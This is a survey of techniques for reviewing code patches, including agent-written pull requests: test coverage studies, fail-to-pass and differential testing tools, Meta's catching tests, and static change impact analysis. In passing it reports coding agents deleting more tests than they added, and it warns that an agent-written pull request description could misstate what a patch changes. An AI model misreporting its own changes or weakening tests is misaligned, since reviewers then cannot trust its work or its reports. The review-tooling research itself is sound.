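Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured how much of agents' code the tests run. They collected 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents to Java and Python projects. Of the 4,387 that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests. For merged pull requests in projects that they could build, they ran the full test suite and recorded changed-line coverage. If the agent had added or edited tests, they also ran the suite without those test changes, to see how much the project's existing tests covered and how much the agent's tests added.

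| Changed-line coverage | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests only, all measured pull requests | 61.5% (213 pull requests) | 27.0% (1,664 pull requests) |
| Pull requests with test changes, agent's tests removed | 70.5% (64 pull requests) | 24.8% (605 pull requests) |
| The same pull requests, agent's tests restored | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of these in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

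In nearly two thirds of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Passing tests in these pull requests show that the patch did not break the other behavior they check, but they provide almost no evidence about the new code.

New tests in the diff also do not always improve coverage of the changed lines. Among the Java pull requests where the agent's test changes did not raise coverage, 42.2% already had full coverage, so the lack of a gain was harmless. In the others, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain contained new tests, but these did not run any changed lines that the existing tests had missed. Dipongkor and colleagues do not know why. The tests may have exercised different code, or they may have failed to start in the researchers' rebuilt copy of the project.

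Code that handles errors had the worst coverage. Tests never ran 81.0% of the 1,356 new Python lines in blocks that catch exceptions. In Java the share was 86.0%, but of only 43 lines. Reviewers should look closely at these lines because they run only when something else has gone wrong, so a mistake there can go unnoticed for a long time. Wang and colleagues found such a mistake in a wrong patch, which had a handler for a nonexistent exception. A coverage report would have marked that line as not run.

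The sample consists of merged pull requests in 10 Java and 34 Python projects, and the Java projects were smaller than average for the dataset. It has no human comparison group, so the low coverage may be typical of the projects rather than the agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found similar coverage in agent-supported and human pull requests within the same projects. Whatever the cause, these Python figures are so far below Google's 90% that displaying coverage could plausibly improve the tests more here than it did in Google's experiment.

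### Counting only fail-to-pass tests

A stricter measure of coverage ignores tests that would have passed without the patch. In *ADAPT*, Haratian, Akar and Tüzün (2026) count a changed line as covered only if it is run by a fail-to-pass test, one that fails before the patch and passes after it. They do this because a project's existing tests often run a modified function anyway, which raises the coverage figure even if none of those tests checks the new behavior.

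ADAPT is an AI agent that writes tests for a finished pull request. It reads the diff, writes candidate tests in new files and submits them to a checking tool, which runs them on the new version and then on the old one in a separate copy of the project. If no test passes on the new version, the tool tells the agent to correct its tests. If some pass there but none fails on the old version, it tells the agent to make the assertions more specific. Once at least one test fails on the old version and passes on the new one (a fail-to-pass test), the tool reruns only the fail-to-pass tests with coverage recording and lists the changed lines they miss, which the agent keeps working on.

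ADAPT produced a fail-to-pass test for 383 of 426 pull requests (89.9%) with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and for 264 with the older GPT-4o. Over both sets of runs the agent submitted 6,713 test cases, of which only 992 were fail-to-pass. An ordinary coverage report would also have counted the changed lines run by any of the others that passed on the new version. In a separate trial on 137 pull requests to three scientific Python projects, ADAPT's fail-to-pass tests ran every changed line in 115 (83.9%), so tests that meet the stricter rule can still reach full coverage. The manual check from the previous section, undoing the source edits and rerunning the new tests, is a cruder version of this rule. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) uses the same reversal as one of its measures of test quality.

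The rule does not suit every patch. A refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, should have no fail-to-pass tests, so its coverage under this rule is zero however well the existing tests protect it. The rule can also overrate the tests for new functions. If a patch had introduced `view` from the buffer example, `test_view` would fail on the old version because the function did not exist, and pass on the new one. It would count as a fail-to-pass test with full coverage, yet it would not detect an empty buffer. A surviving mutant would expose that gap.

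ADAPT also treats the patched program as the specification of what the tests should expect. Haratian and colleagues acknowledge that fail-to-pass tests measure sensitivity to the change, not whether the change is correct. For example, the faulty Django guard passes the fail-to-pass test with the string `'true'`. That test would run both the condition and the `raise` statement, and would kill the mutant that deletes the `raise`. Coverage would be 100% under ADAPT's rule, but Django would still accept `isnull=1`.

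## Running the old and new versions and comparing them

Someone has to choose the expected result of every test, and a poor choice can hide a fault. The old version of a program also provides expected results, at no extra effort. Most patches should leave most behavior unchanged, so on any input a patch was not meant to affect, a reviewer can expect the new version to do what the old one did. Execution comparison lists the inputs where the two versions disagree.

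Each entry on that list is a behavioral difference. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, define the term for a test that runs on both versions. A behavioral difference exists if:

- only one version raises an error,
- both raise errors, but of different types, or
- neither raises an error, and the outputs differ.

Under this definition, a reworded error message does not count, and neither does a change in speed or memory use.

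Suppose a shop gives a 10% discount on large orders, and a patch makes this edit:

```diff
 def discount(total):
-    if total >= 100:
+    if total > 100:
         return total * 0.10
     return 0
```

The shop's tests check an order of 50 euros and an order of 150 euros. Both tests pass on both versions. Together they run every line and take both outcomes of the condition, so line, branch and changed-line coverage are all 100%. But the two versions differ on one input, an order of exactly 100 euros, for which the old version gives a discount of 10 euros and the new version gives none.

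A reviewer learns more from that one result than from the diff, where the missing equals sign is easy to overlook. The difference is intended if the request was to reserve the discount for orders over 100 euros, but it is a bug if the request was to tidy up the function.

Running both versions helps only if one of the inputs is 100. A tool that picks whole numbers at random between 1 and 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of picking 100 in 100 attempts. Researchers have tried two better sources of inputs, the project's existing tests and new tests that a language model writes after reading the diff.

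### Recording the runs of existing tests

An existing test may exercise far more behavior than its assertions check. *Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* (Etemadi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents Collector-Sahab, a tool for Java programs that records some of that behavior and prints it in the diff. It needs the old and new versions of the program and a test that runs at least part of the changed code.

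The tool first pairs up the lines that are identical in both versions of each method the patch touches, so that it can compare the variables at those lines. It then adds code to both versions. Each time the program reaches a paired line, this code saves the value of every variable visible there and the chain of calls that led to that point. Variables can hold objects that contain other objects, so a depth setting limits how far inside them the tool looks.

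After running the test on both versions, Collector-Sahab reduces each recording to a list of facts of the form "on this line, this variable had this value". It keeps only the variables that the line reads, then removes every fact that appears in both lists, which leaves the values that occurred in only one version. There are often too many to show, so the tool prints the first one from each version beside the changed code. For one fix to a mathematics library, the note shows that during a particular test the variable `j` was 24 only in the new version and 27 only in the old.

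In the discount example, a test with an order of 100 euros would produce a similar note, because only the old version's recording would show `total = 100` at the line that calculates the discount. With orders of 50 and 150 euros, the two recordings would match and the tool would print nothing. It can only show differences that the existing tests trigger.

The older viewer didiffff, by Kanda, Shimari and Inoue, leaves more of the work to the reviewer. It also records the values that variables take during a test on each version. In the source code, it colors a variable blue if its two lists of values have the same length but different contents, and green if the lists differ in length. Clicking on a variable brings up both lists. Kanda and colleagues demonstrate it on a fix that changes one variable, `sum`, from a whole number to a decimal. The viewer shows that the old version had rounded off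 a distance of 0.00001, and that a loop further down now picks a different item. The tool does not line up the two lists entry by entry, because there is often no single right way to do it. For example, several different changes in the execution could turn the values 1, 1, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 1, 1.

Etemadi and colleagues compared the two tools on 584 patches that automatic repair programs wrote for known bugs in two Java libraries. Collector-Sahab found a difference to print for 555 of them (95%), and didiffff found one for 377. Most of the gap arose because didiffff does not look inside objects or at values that a method returns directly. The benchmark was easy for both tools because each bug comes with a test that fails on the faulty code and is likely to expose a difference.

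Collector-Sahab revealed much less about ordinary changes. The researchers collected 50 recent commits from ten open-source projects, all with a test that ran the changed code. The tool ran out of memory on two and found a value unique to one version in 30 of the other 48. In 13 of those 30, the value differed only because of randomness or the machine's file paths. A setting removes such noise by ignoring file paths, running each version three times and keeping only values that appear in all three runs. With that setting on, the tool found a value unique to one version in 17 of the 48 commits, about 35%.

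Eight people scored the printed notes from 1 to 5. The four professional developers gave Collector-Sahab a median of 3.3 for usefulness. The four students gave it 2.3 and rated didiffff higher, at 3.3. Six of the eight preferred Collector-Sahab overall. Each person scored notes for three diffs, and nobody measured whether the notes helped anyone judge a patch correctly.

One note was also true but misleading. The variable `method` was empty, but the note listed a field of `method` as false, which suggests that `method` held an object. The tool had read the field from the class that such objects belong to.

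### Writing tests to separate the versions

Testora, which Pradel (2025) describes in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, has a language model write new tests for each pull request instead of depending on the project's own. Pradel tried it on four widely used Python libraries: keras (deep learning), marshmallow (converting data between formats), pandas (data analysis) and SciPy (scientific computing).

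Testora first skips pull requests that change only tests, documentation or comments, and those that change more than three source files. In one trial, this left 525 of 1,274 merged pull requests. For each of these, the tool identifies the changed functions and gives their names and the diff to GPT-4o-mini, asking for ten ordinary usage examples and ten corner cases that might expose a difference. It sends the request twice, once with the full diff and once with only the source code changes, because slightly different prompts produce different tests. It discards duplicates and any test that calls the library's private functions, since users would not call them.

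The resulting tests mostly print results instead of asserting them, so the model does not have to predict the correct output. Testora builds the library as it was just before the change and just after it, runs every test on both builds and compares everything printed, including errors. If the outputs differ, it takes further steps before reporting anything:

1. It drops the test if both versions raised an error, because the test has probably called the library incorrectly.
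2. It runs the test again on both versions and drops it if the difference has gone.
3. It deletes lines from the end of the test, one at a time, for as long as the difference remains, which leaves a short example for a person to read.
4. It drops the test if the project's latest code no longer behaves like the new version. This step matters only for old pull requests.

One of these examples passes 14 numbers to SciPy's function for estimating differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of values is. According to its description, the pull request added support for another kind of array. For the same 14 numbers, the function returned 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 after it. The SciPy developers had merged the change without noticing the difference.

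Testora found differences in 100 of the 525 pull requests (19%), ranging from 57 of 157 in SciPy to none of 160 in keras. In many cases, the tests never reached the changed code. A patch often edits an internal function that users cannot call directly, and the model has to guess which public function leads to it.

DiffTestGen builds on Testora and supplies that missing route. If the changed function is private, the tool traces its callers, then their callers, until it reaches functions that users can call. It keeps up to five of the shortest routes and adds their entry functions to the prompt, with each one's import line and documentation. The model gets up to five attempts to correct a generated test that contains a syntax error or calls a private function, and up to five attempts to repair a test that crashes on both versions. A test that still crashes stays in the set, because running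 it can provide information about the code's behavior and coverage.

DiffTestGen then measures how much of the change each test ran. Unlike changed-line coverage, its measure includes deleted lines, which it counts when the old version runs:

union coverage = (deleted lines run in the old version + added lines run in the new version) / (all deleted lines + all added lines)

A modified line counts as one deleted and one added, and only executable lines count. If some changed lines remain unrun, DiffTestGen picks the existing test that came closest to them and adds comments to the code showing which lines that test reached and missed. The model uses the marked code to write more tests. The loop ends when coverage reaches 100% or stops rising. Finally, DiffTestGen reruns every test on each version and discards any whose result has changed since the first run.

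Hu and colleagues tested the tool on 463 pull requests and found behavioral differences in 78.2% of them. Most of these, 439, came from Pradel's collection, and on those the researchers also ran Testora with the same newer model, GPT-5 mini:

| Result on 439 pull requests | Testora | Testora with nearly five times as many tests | DiffTestGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a behavioral difference | 251 (57%) | 277 (63%) | 350 (80%) |
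| Average union coverage | 77.1% | 80.7% | 92.7% |
| Model cost per pull request | $0.018 | $0.045 | $0.041 |
| Time per pull request | 8.9 minutes | 25.4 minutes | 15.9 minutes |

Showing the model how to reach the code helped Testora far more than writing many more tests. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Testora found differences in 251 pull requests with neither entry-point information nor the coverage loop. Adding only the entry-point information raised that number to 330, while adding only the coverage loop raised it to 261. In one keras pull request that changed a single line, every Testora test failed with an import error because the model lacked the function's location.

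Testora improved from 19% in Pradel's trial to 57% in this later trial. The newer model probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later trial left out pull requests with no Python changes and Pradel's dropped any difference that later commits had removed.

High coverage would not guarantee that the tool finds the difference in the discount function. The patch deletes one line and adds one, and an order of 50 euros runs both, so union coverage is already 100% and the coverage loop would stop. The tool would then depend on the model to notice `>=` and `>` in the diff and try an order of 100 euros, which a good model very likely would.

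### Separating wanted differences from unwanted ones

A tool that finds differences in four out of five pull requests creates a new problem, because most of those differences are the reason somebody wrote the patch. Testora deals with this by comparing each difference with what people wrote about the change. It gives the language model the short test, both outputs, the diff and the documentation of the functions involved, together with the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. The model then has to answer five questions:

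1. Is the difference noteworthy, or is it a minor matter such as formatting?
2. Is it likely to come from random behavior?
3. Does the test use only the library's public functions?
4. Does it pass inputs that the documentation allows?
5. Does the difference match what the developer intended?

Testora reports a difference only if it is noteworthy, repeatable, reachable through public functions, produced by valid inputs, and apparently unintended. The entropy result met all five conditions, and it appeared unintended because nothing in the pull request mentioned changing the calculation. Another SciPy pull request changed the last few digits of a result, from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438. Its description stated that it would improve numerical precision, so the model classified the difference as intended.

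To evaluate Testora's classifier, Pradel labeled 164 differences by hand, 139 as intended and 25 as unintended. The classifier caught 15 of the 25 unintended differences, a recall of 60%. Its precision was 58%, the share of reported differences that were unintended, which implies about 11 false alarms. When Pradel replaced the five questions with a single one about intent, recall rose to 91% but precision fell to 24%, so about three out of four reports were false alarms.

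Precision also depends on how common unintended differences are, just as the value of a passing test depends on how many patches are correct. The classifier wrongly flagged about 8% of the intended differences in Pradel's sample, where 15% of all differences were unintended. If it kept this rate and its 60% recall on a project where only 5% were unintended, then out of 1,000 differences it would flag 30 of the 50 unintended ones and about 75 of the 950 intended ones. Fewer than three in ten flagged differences would be unintended. A test generator that finds more differences can therefore lower the classifier's precision if most of the additional differences are intended.

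This did not happen in the one small trial available. Hu and colleagues took the 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference and passed up to five tests from each to Testora's classifier. It flagged seven of the pull requests. On inspection, five were real regressions (faults in something that used to work) and two were false alarms. Nobody inspected the other 63, so the classifier may have missed some regressions.

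Across all his trials, Pradel's tool, Testora, found 19 regressions in merged code that the projects' own tests and reviewers had missed. He reported the 13 that were still present, and by March 2025 the developers had confirmed ten and fixed eight. Testora also found 11 pull requests that had fixed a bug by accident. One was a pandas change meant only to improve speed, which also stopped a crash when grouping rows with missing labels. On average, checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes and cost $0.003 in model fees, with most of the time spent building the two versions and running the tests.

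The stated intent of an agent's patch is less reliable evidence for a reviewer because the agent usually writes the title, description and commit messages itself. In Pradel's trials, the descriptions generally came from developers who knew what they wanted. If an agent asked to tidy the discount function adds that it "applies the discount to orders over 100 euros", a classifier that relies on the description will accept the lost discount as intended. The original issue or request is a safer guide, because somebody wrote it before the patch existed.

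### Tests at Meta that are supposed to fail

Meta has used a similar approach in its own review process. Its researchers distinguish hardening tests, which pass when an engineer adds them and guard against future mistakes, from catching tests, which fail on the change under review and so may reveal a mistake in it. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call a test "just-in-time" for a change if it exists by the time the author submits that change but did not exist in time for the previous version.

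The catching tests that Meta generates pass on the old version and fail on the new one, the reverse of a fail-to-pass test. They find behavioral differences by recording the old behavior as the expected result. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of generating them. Both run overnight on spare computers, and only on changes that another system has rated as risky.

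The simpler method treats the author's change as a mutant of the old version. A language model tries to write a test that the old version passes and the changed version fails. In the discount example, it would look for an input for which `>=` and `>` give different results, and assert that an order of 100 euros earns 10 euros off.

The other method starts from the purpose of the change, which a language model infers from the code, the title and the summary. The model then lists ways in which an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong. For each risk, the system plants a corresponding fault in a copy of the old version and generates a test that passes on the old version but fails on the faulty copy. It then runs the test on the author's change. A failure suggests that the author may have made the mistake the model listed, or a related one.

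Becker and colleagues call every test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one a "weak catch", since the engineer may have wanted the behavior to change. The table compares the two methods with tests that Meta's existing generators wrote for the old version without seeing the change:

| How the tests came about | Tests generated | Share of tests that were weak catches | Share of changes with a weak catch |
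|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred purpose and risks | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Written for the old version, no coverage target | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Written for the old version to kill mutants | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The paper's headline claim is that change-aware tests produce four times as many weak catches as hardening tests. The two change-aware methods together had a weak-catch rate of 3.8% per test, about four times the rate for hardening tests that had to kill a mutant or add coverage, but less than twice the rate for tests with no such requirement. Weak catches are only candidates, and most turned out to be false alarms.

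Much of the engineering effort went into weeding out false alarms. The team read 600 weak catches and turned the recurring patterns into rules. Typical false alarms came from tests with a badly built stand-in for another part of the system, or tests that required an exact number of calls to a function. More promising signs included a value that flipped from true to false although nobody had edited the expression that defines it, and any change in behavior from a patch that was only supposed to reorganize code. Three language models also judged each weak catch. Discarding the lowest-scoring ones cut the number that people had to read by about 70%.

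From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about the candidates that survived. The message described the change in behavior, without showing a test, and asked whether they had expected it. Eight engineers (19.5%) confirmed a bug, and four of these bugs would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 had intended the change, and dismissing the question took them a few minutes at most.

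This hit rate is low, but false alarms take little time to dismiss when the question is easy to answer. An engineer can tell at a glance whether an order of 100 euros should lose its discount, but needs far longer to decide whether a new ordering of the items in a large data structure matters. Becker and colleagues therefore give more weight to candidates that an engineer could dismiss quickly. The method also relies on the engineer having written the change recently and remembering its purpose. With an agent's patch, the question would have to go to the person who requested the work, who may not know the code well enough to answer as quickly.

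In a short account of the project, Meta (2026) presents these tests as a response to the pace of agent-written code. The tests never enter the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them. Meta also claims that they need human attention only when they have caught a bug. The trial does not support that claim, because about four in five of the engineers contacted had no bug, and team members had already read the candidates to decide whom to contact.

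### When a comparison finds nothing

An empty list of differences can mean that the two versions behave alike, or that the tool never tried an input that would reveal a difference. Pradel's trial found no difference in any of the 160 keras pull requests it checked, but Hu and colleagues, working from the same collection, later found differences in 24 keras pull requests that even the updated Testora had missed. The classifier flagged four of them as regressions. Across all the projects it flagged seven, of which two were false alarms, so at least two of the four in keras were real bugs.

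The tools compare printed output and errors, so they don't detect when a patch makes a function ten times slower or writes the wrong data to a file that the test never reads. Testora and DiffTestGen handle Python libraries with documented public functions, and skip any change to more than three source files. The pull requests in Hu and colleagues' main set averaged only 12 changed lines, while agents can produce patches of hundreds of lines.

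If a function returns a random number, its output will differ between the old and new versions every time, so repeating the comparison will not reveal that the difference is a false alarm. This may be why Testora's classifier includes a separate question about random behavior. DiffTestGen and Collector-Sahab use a better control. They also compare each version with itself, because a difference between two runs of the same version cannot be attributed to the patch.

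But the same control can hide a real fault. Suppose that a patch introduces a timing error that makes a previously stable function fail on half of its runs. A reviewer needs to know about this, but DiffTestGen will discard the test as flaky if the two runs of the new version give different results. A tool could avoid this by separately reporting any test that was stable on the old version and became unstable on the new one.

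Omissions are a harder problem, because there may be no difference to find. Suppose that a tool runs both versions of the Django example, where the agent's guard lets the integer 1 through, with three non-boolean values:

| Value given to `isnull` | Old version | New version | Reported as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'true'` | accepts it | raises an error | yes |
| `2` | accepts it | raises an error | yes |
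| `1` | accepts it | accepts it | no |

Both reported differences are what the ticket asked for, so a classifier such as Testora's would rightly mark them as intended, and a reviewer would see nothing suspicious. The defect is in the row that the tool leaves out. Wang and colleagues' PatchDiff could expose it, because it compares the agent's patch with the developers' accepted fix rather than with the old version. But a reviewer of a new pull request has no accepted fix.

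This limitation matters a great deal for agent patches that haven't been properly tested. Among the failed attempts that Guo and colleagues studied, omissions outnumbered regressions by 76 to 9. Comparing versions is a poor way to find most of those faults, and a fail-to-pass test that closely follows the request works much better.

The balance shifts once a patch has passed such tests. Half of the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues identified by hand had solved the issue but broken something else, and here the old version is a useful witness. Take the SymPy patch that stopped checking for imaginary coordinates whenever automatic evaluation was off. With evaluation off, the old version raised an error for every point on the plane, including ordinary ones, and the new version raises none. A comparison would therefore list at least two kinds of difference:

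- The new version creates an ordinary point where the old one raised an error, which is the fix that the issue requested.
- The new version also creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, where the old one correctly refused.

The fault would be much easier to spot in this list than in the diff, provided the tool tried an imaginary coordinate. A classifier might still miss it, because the fault would show up as an error that disappears, which is the change requested in the issue.

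Reviewers can also use the comparison to look for omissions if they start from the request instead of the tool's list. They write down a few inputs whose behavior ought to change, run both versions on them, and treat any unchanged result as a warning. For the Django ticket, one obvious input is `isnull=1`, which the maintainer had mentioned as a likely mistake. Both versions return the same articles for it, so the patch does not make the requested change.

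## Static analysis of what else a change may affect

Running two versions of a program and comparing them reveals a difference only if somebody finds an input that triggers it. Static change impact analysis needs no inputs because it works on the source code without running the program. It starts from a patch's changes and identifies the other parts of the program that could behave differently as a result, called the impact set. This set gives a reviewer a list of places outside the diff to check, but it does not establish that their behavior changes or that they contain a fault.

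### From a changed line to an impact set

Take the shop's `discount` function again, where a patch replaced `total >= 100` with `total > 100`. Suppose that the program also contains these functions, none of which appears in the diff:

```python
def amount_due(total):
    return total - discount(total)

def bill(order):
    due = amount_due(order.total)
    print("Due:", due)
    print("Ship to:", order.address)
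    if due > 1000:
        ask_manager(order)

def quote(total):
    rule = getattr(pricing, settings["rule"])
    return total - rule(total)
```

A typical analysis takes four steps:

1. It compares the old and new versions and marks the elements that changed, here the condition in `discount`.
2. It builds a graph of the program. The nodes are functions or single statements, and the links between them are of three main kinds. A call links `amount_due` to `discount`. A data dependency links a statement to the one that produced a value it uses, so `print("Due:", due)` depends on the line that sets `due`. A control dependency links a statement to the condition that decides whether it runs, so the call to `ask_manager` depends on `if due > 1000`.
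3. It follows the links outward from the changed element until it reaches nothing new. The condition in `discount` decides which value the function returns, `amount_due` uses that value, and `bill` stores the result in `due`. From there the trail leads to the first `print`, to the `if`, and to `ask_manager`.
4. It reports what it reached: `amount_due`, `bill` and `ask_manager`.

A tool that works with whole functions reports all of `bill`, while one that works with individual statements can leave out the line that prints the address, which is unrelated to the discount. Programmers call the resulting set of statements a slice.

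The same procedure also helps after a failure. In *Change Impact Graphs*, German, Hassan and Robles start from all the functions that developers modified during a chosen period and trace their influence through the rest of the system, because a change can cause a failure in code that nobody modified.

### Misses and false alarms

Two ratios describe how good an impact set is:

precision = (reported parts that the change really affects) / (all reported parts)

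recall = (reported parts that the change really affects) / (all parts that the change really affects)

In the shop, the patch changes the result only for orders of exactly 100 euros. `amount_due(100)` now returns 100 instead of 90, and `bill` prints the new amount. `ask_manager` is a false alarm, because neither 90 nor 100 is above 1,000. The analysis missed `quote`, which the patch affects if the shop's settings name `discount` as the rule to apply. Precision is 2/3, because the patch affects two of the three functions reported. If `quote` is affected, the analysis found two of three affected functions, so recall is also 2/3.

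The false alarm occurs because a conservative analysis keeps every link that it cannot rule out. To clear `ask_manager`, it would have to work out which amounts can change and compare them with 1,000, which it does not attempt. Method calls cause the same problem on a larger scale. If five classes define a method called `price`, and the source code does not settle which class `item` belongs to, then `item.price()` gets a link to all five methods. *On the Effectiveness of Machine Learning-based Call-Graph Pruning*, a 2024 study of Java programs, describes such graphs as sound but imprecise, meaning that they include the calls that can happen along with many that never do. Researchers have trained models to remove the false links, but the models also remove some real ones, which lowers recall.

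Static analysis can miss calls that a program chooses while it is running. Python's `getattr` looks up a function by name, and `quote` gets that name from a settings file, so nothing in the source code connects `quote` to `discount`. Code that a program assembles as text and then executes is equally hard to trace. Django relies heavily on name lookup. When it builds a query, it splits `author__isnull=True` at the double underscore and searches for a lookup called `isnull`. A plain call graph would therefore not connect an application's queries to the function that the agent edited, and a reviewer could see an almost empty impact set for a patch that affects thousands of queries.

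Other sources of information can fill some of these gaps. *Caprese* (2026), a tool for JavaScript programs that run on Node.js, combines dependencies recorded while the program runs with patterns in its change history, such as functions that developers have tended to change together. A recording would show `quote` calling `discount`, as long as `quote` ran during it. History is also one of the few sources that can hint at an omission. If nearly every past edit to one function came with an edit to another, and a patch changes only the first, the reviewer has a reason to ask about the second. In a survey by Tao and colleagues, Microsoft engineers found whether a change had left something out the hardest question to answer.

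### False alarms from a moved brace

An impact analysis can also go wrong at its first step, before it follows any links. Hanam, Mesbah and Holmes (2019), in *Aiding Code Change Understanding with Semantic Change Impact Analysis*, illustrate this with a JavaScript function that calculates the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle. A developer moves its opening brace to a new line (the body is shortened here):

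```diff
-function pythag(a, b) {
+function pythag(a, b)
+{
   return Math.sqrt(a * a + b * b);
 }
 x = pythag(3, 4);
```

The value of `x` is 5 before and after the change. Most earlier tools took their list of changed elements from a text diff, which marks the line that defines `pythag` as changed without showing which part of the definition is different. The diff doesn't rule out that `pythag` now returns something else, so the analysis still reports that the change affects `x`.

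Comparing syntax trees instead of lines avoids this problem. A syntax tree is the structure that a compiler builds from source code, with a node for each function, condition, call and so on. The tree doesn't record line breaks, so the two trees here are identical and the impact set is empty. Hanam and colleagues tested this approach on about 2,000 commits from three Node.js projects. Starting their analysis from syntax trees instead of a text diff removed between 23% and 49% of the reported dependencies, depending on the type of dependency. The analysis was otherwise the same, so this reduction covers only the false alarms caused by the text diff, and any that arise because the analysis itself is conservative remain.

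A longer version of the example shows another problem: conventional analysis lumps the consequences of different edits together. The developer also renames the function to `hypLength`, adds a call `hypLength(6, 8)`, and changes the check for missing arguments from `a == null || b == null` to `!a || !b`. The rename is harmless and the extra call is presumably deliberate, but the new check alters the function's behavior because JavaScript treats 0 as false. `hypLength(0, 4)` now returns `undefined`, where the old function returned 4. A reviewer has to find this change in one long list of dependent lines.

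Hanam and colleagues' own tool, SemCIA, therefore produces four slices: code that uses a new or renamed variable, code that a new value reaches, code that runs because of a new or modified call, and code that runs under a modified condition. It steps through the program without calculating values and labels everything as changed or unchanged. If a patch replaces `y = 0` with `y = 1`, then `y` is changed, `w = x` is unchanged, and `z = x * y` is changed. The tool would label `z` as changed even if `x` were 0 and `z` were therefore 0 in both versions, so this analysis is conservative too. Nearly every analysis took less than a second, partly because the tool looks at one file at a time, but this also means it cannot show how a change affects the rest of the project.

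A slower approach is to try to prove that an edit does not change a program's behaviour. Gyori, Lahiri and Partush (2016), in *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations*, argue that precise analysis could spare developers much of the testing and review of refactorings. Their method for C and C++ programs checks whether small pieces of modified code are equivalent to the originals, and does not trace further effects from any equivalent piece. It can prove that `x = y` and `x = y + 0` do the same thing, although their syntax trees differ. According to Hanam and colleagues, such proofs take from a few seconds to over an hour for a single method, which limits them mostly to critical code.

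### Two studies with the same eleven people

Hanam and colleagues first tested whether conventional impact analysis helps reviewers at all. They recruited eight graduate students and three professional developers, and chose three commits from JavaScript projects that none of them knew. Each commit changed a single file and inserted between 10 and 30 lines. The participants had up to seven minutes for each review, with one of four tasks:

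- find a new variable that hides an existing variable of the same name,
- find a wrong condition,
- find a call with missing or misordered arguments,
- find every call, within the file, to a function whose behavior the commit had changed.

The researchers planted the bugs for the first three tasks. Some reviews used a side-by-side text diff modeled on GitHub's. Others used the same diff with an extra menu for showing the data and control dependencies of the changed lines. The 11 participants completed 64 reviews, and the extra information gave no statistically significant benefit. On average, participants were faster with the menu in seven of the twelve combinations of task and commit, and slower in the other five.

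The follow-up study tested SemCIA by extending the first study. The same people did 32 more reviews in the same sessions, on the same commits and with the same four tasks. The table gives the change in average search time relative to the plain diff. Ranges show results from the three commits.

| Task | Conventional impact analysis | SemCIA | p-value for SemCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable that hides another | 29% less to 57% more | 46% to 75% less | 0.013 |
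| Wrong condition | 27% less to 123% more | 59% less to 11% more | 0.378 |
| Wrong arguments | 8% to 33% less | 76% to 84% less | 0.01 |
| Calls to modified functions | 48% less to 4% more | 29% to 59% less | 0.015 |

The paper's introduction puts this saving at 30 to 90% on targeted tasks, but the detailed results support 29 to 84% on three of the four tasks. People also found more with SemCIA. In the longest file, which had 2,389 lines, they found 29% of the calls to modified functions with the plain diff, 42% with conventional analysis and all with SemCIA.

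The savings are large, but the study gave SemCIA favorable conditions. Participants knew what kind of bug to look for, and each kind matched one of the tool's slices. A reviewer of a real pull request does not know in advance whether to open the slice for variables or the one for calls. Between two and five people tried each combination of task, commit and tool in the first study, and the follow-up had no more to work with. The statistical test was an ordinary t-test, which does not allow for the same 11 people having done all the reviews. (One row of the paper's results, for a wrong condition in one commit, is identical to the row for a hidden variable in another, which looks like a copying mistake. It does not change the ranges for the three successful tasks.)

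The task on which SemCIA did not help is the one closest to the Django case. Hanam and colleagues suggest that a wrong condition is easy to locate in a text diff, so the tool could save little searching. Some participants also complained that the slice hid code they wanted to see around the condition. The faulty guard in the Django case is also plainly visible, and impact analysis can only shorten the search for relevant code.

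### Impact analysis in review tools

Reviewers are more likely to look at an impact set if it appears in the review itself. In *BLIMP Tracer*, Wen, Gilbert and colleagues describe a tool of the same name that posts one as a comment on each patch. They built it for a team at Dell EMC whose backup software has more than ten million lines of code. The tool lists the deliverables (the finished programs and libraries that go to customers) that a patch affects. The team's build system must already specify which source files go into each deliverable, so the tool extracts a graph of these relationships from the log of a full build and refreshes it twice a day. It checks for new patches every half hour and follows the graph from each changed file. A comment might show that one file affects ten deliverables and another only two.

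BLIMP Tracer is meant to help reviewers decide which patches need the most attention. A team lead with ten patches waiting might otherwise start with the largest, even if a small edit to a library that many products share carries more risk. Because the build system's graph tracks only whole files, the tool reports a product even when the product uses one function in a file and the patch changes another. A patch that adds a file or edits the build instructions can also make the stored graph wrong, in which case the tool adds a warning.

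Sixteen people answered the survey, including four from other sites. The 45 developers mentioned in the paper's abstract are the on-site staff who received it. Only two respondents had ever used an impact analysis tool. Twelve relied on what they already knew about the system, eleven asked experts, and ten searched the code with general-purpose commands. Five developers then estimated the reach of a patch by their usual methods and tried BLIMP Tracer on the same patch. Three of them said that without a tool they would check only the components that depend directly on the changed file. Wen and colleagues report that all five were faster and more accurate with the tool, but give no times or error counts and acknowledge that participants may have wanted to please them. The survey suggests that such tools could be more useful for agent patches, because a reviewer can't ask an agent that has never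 worked on the system for the kind of knowledge that twelve of the sixteen relied on.

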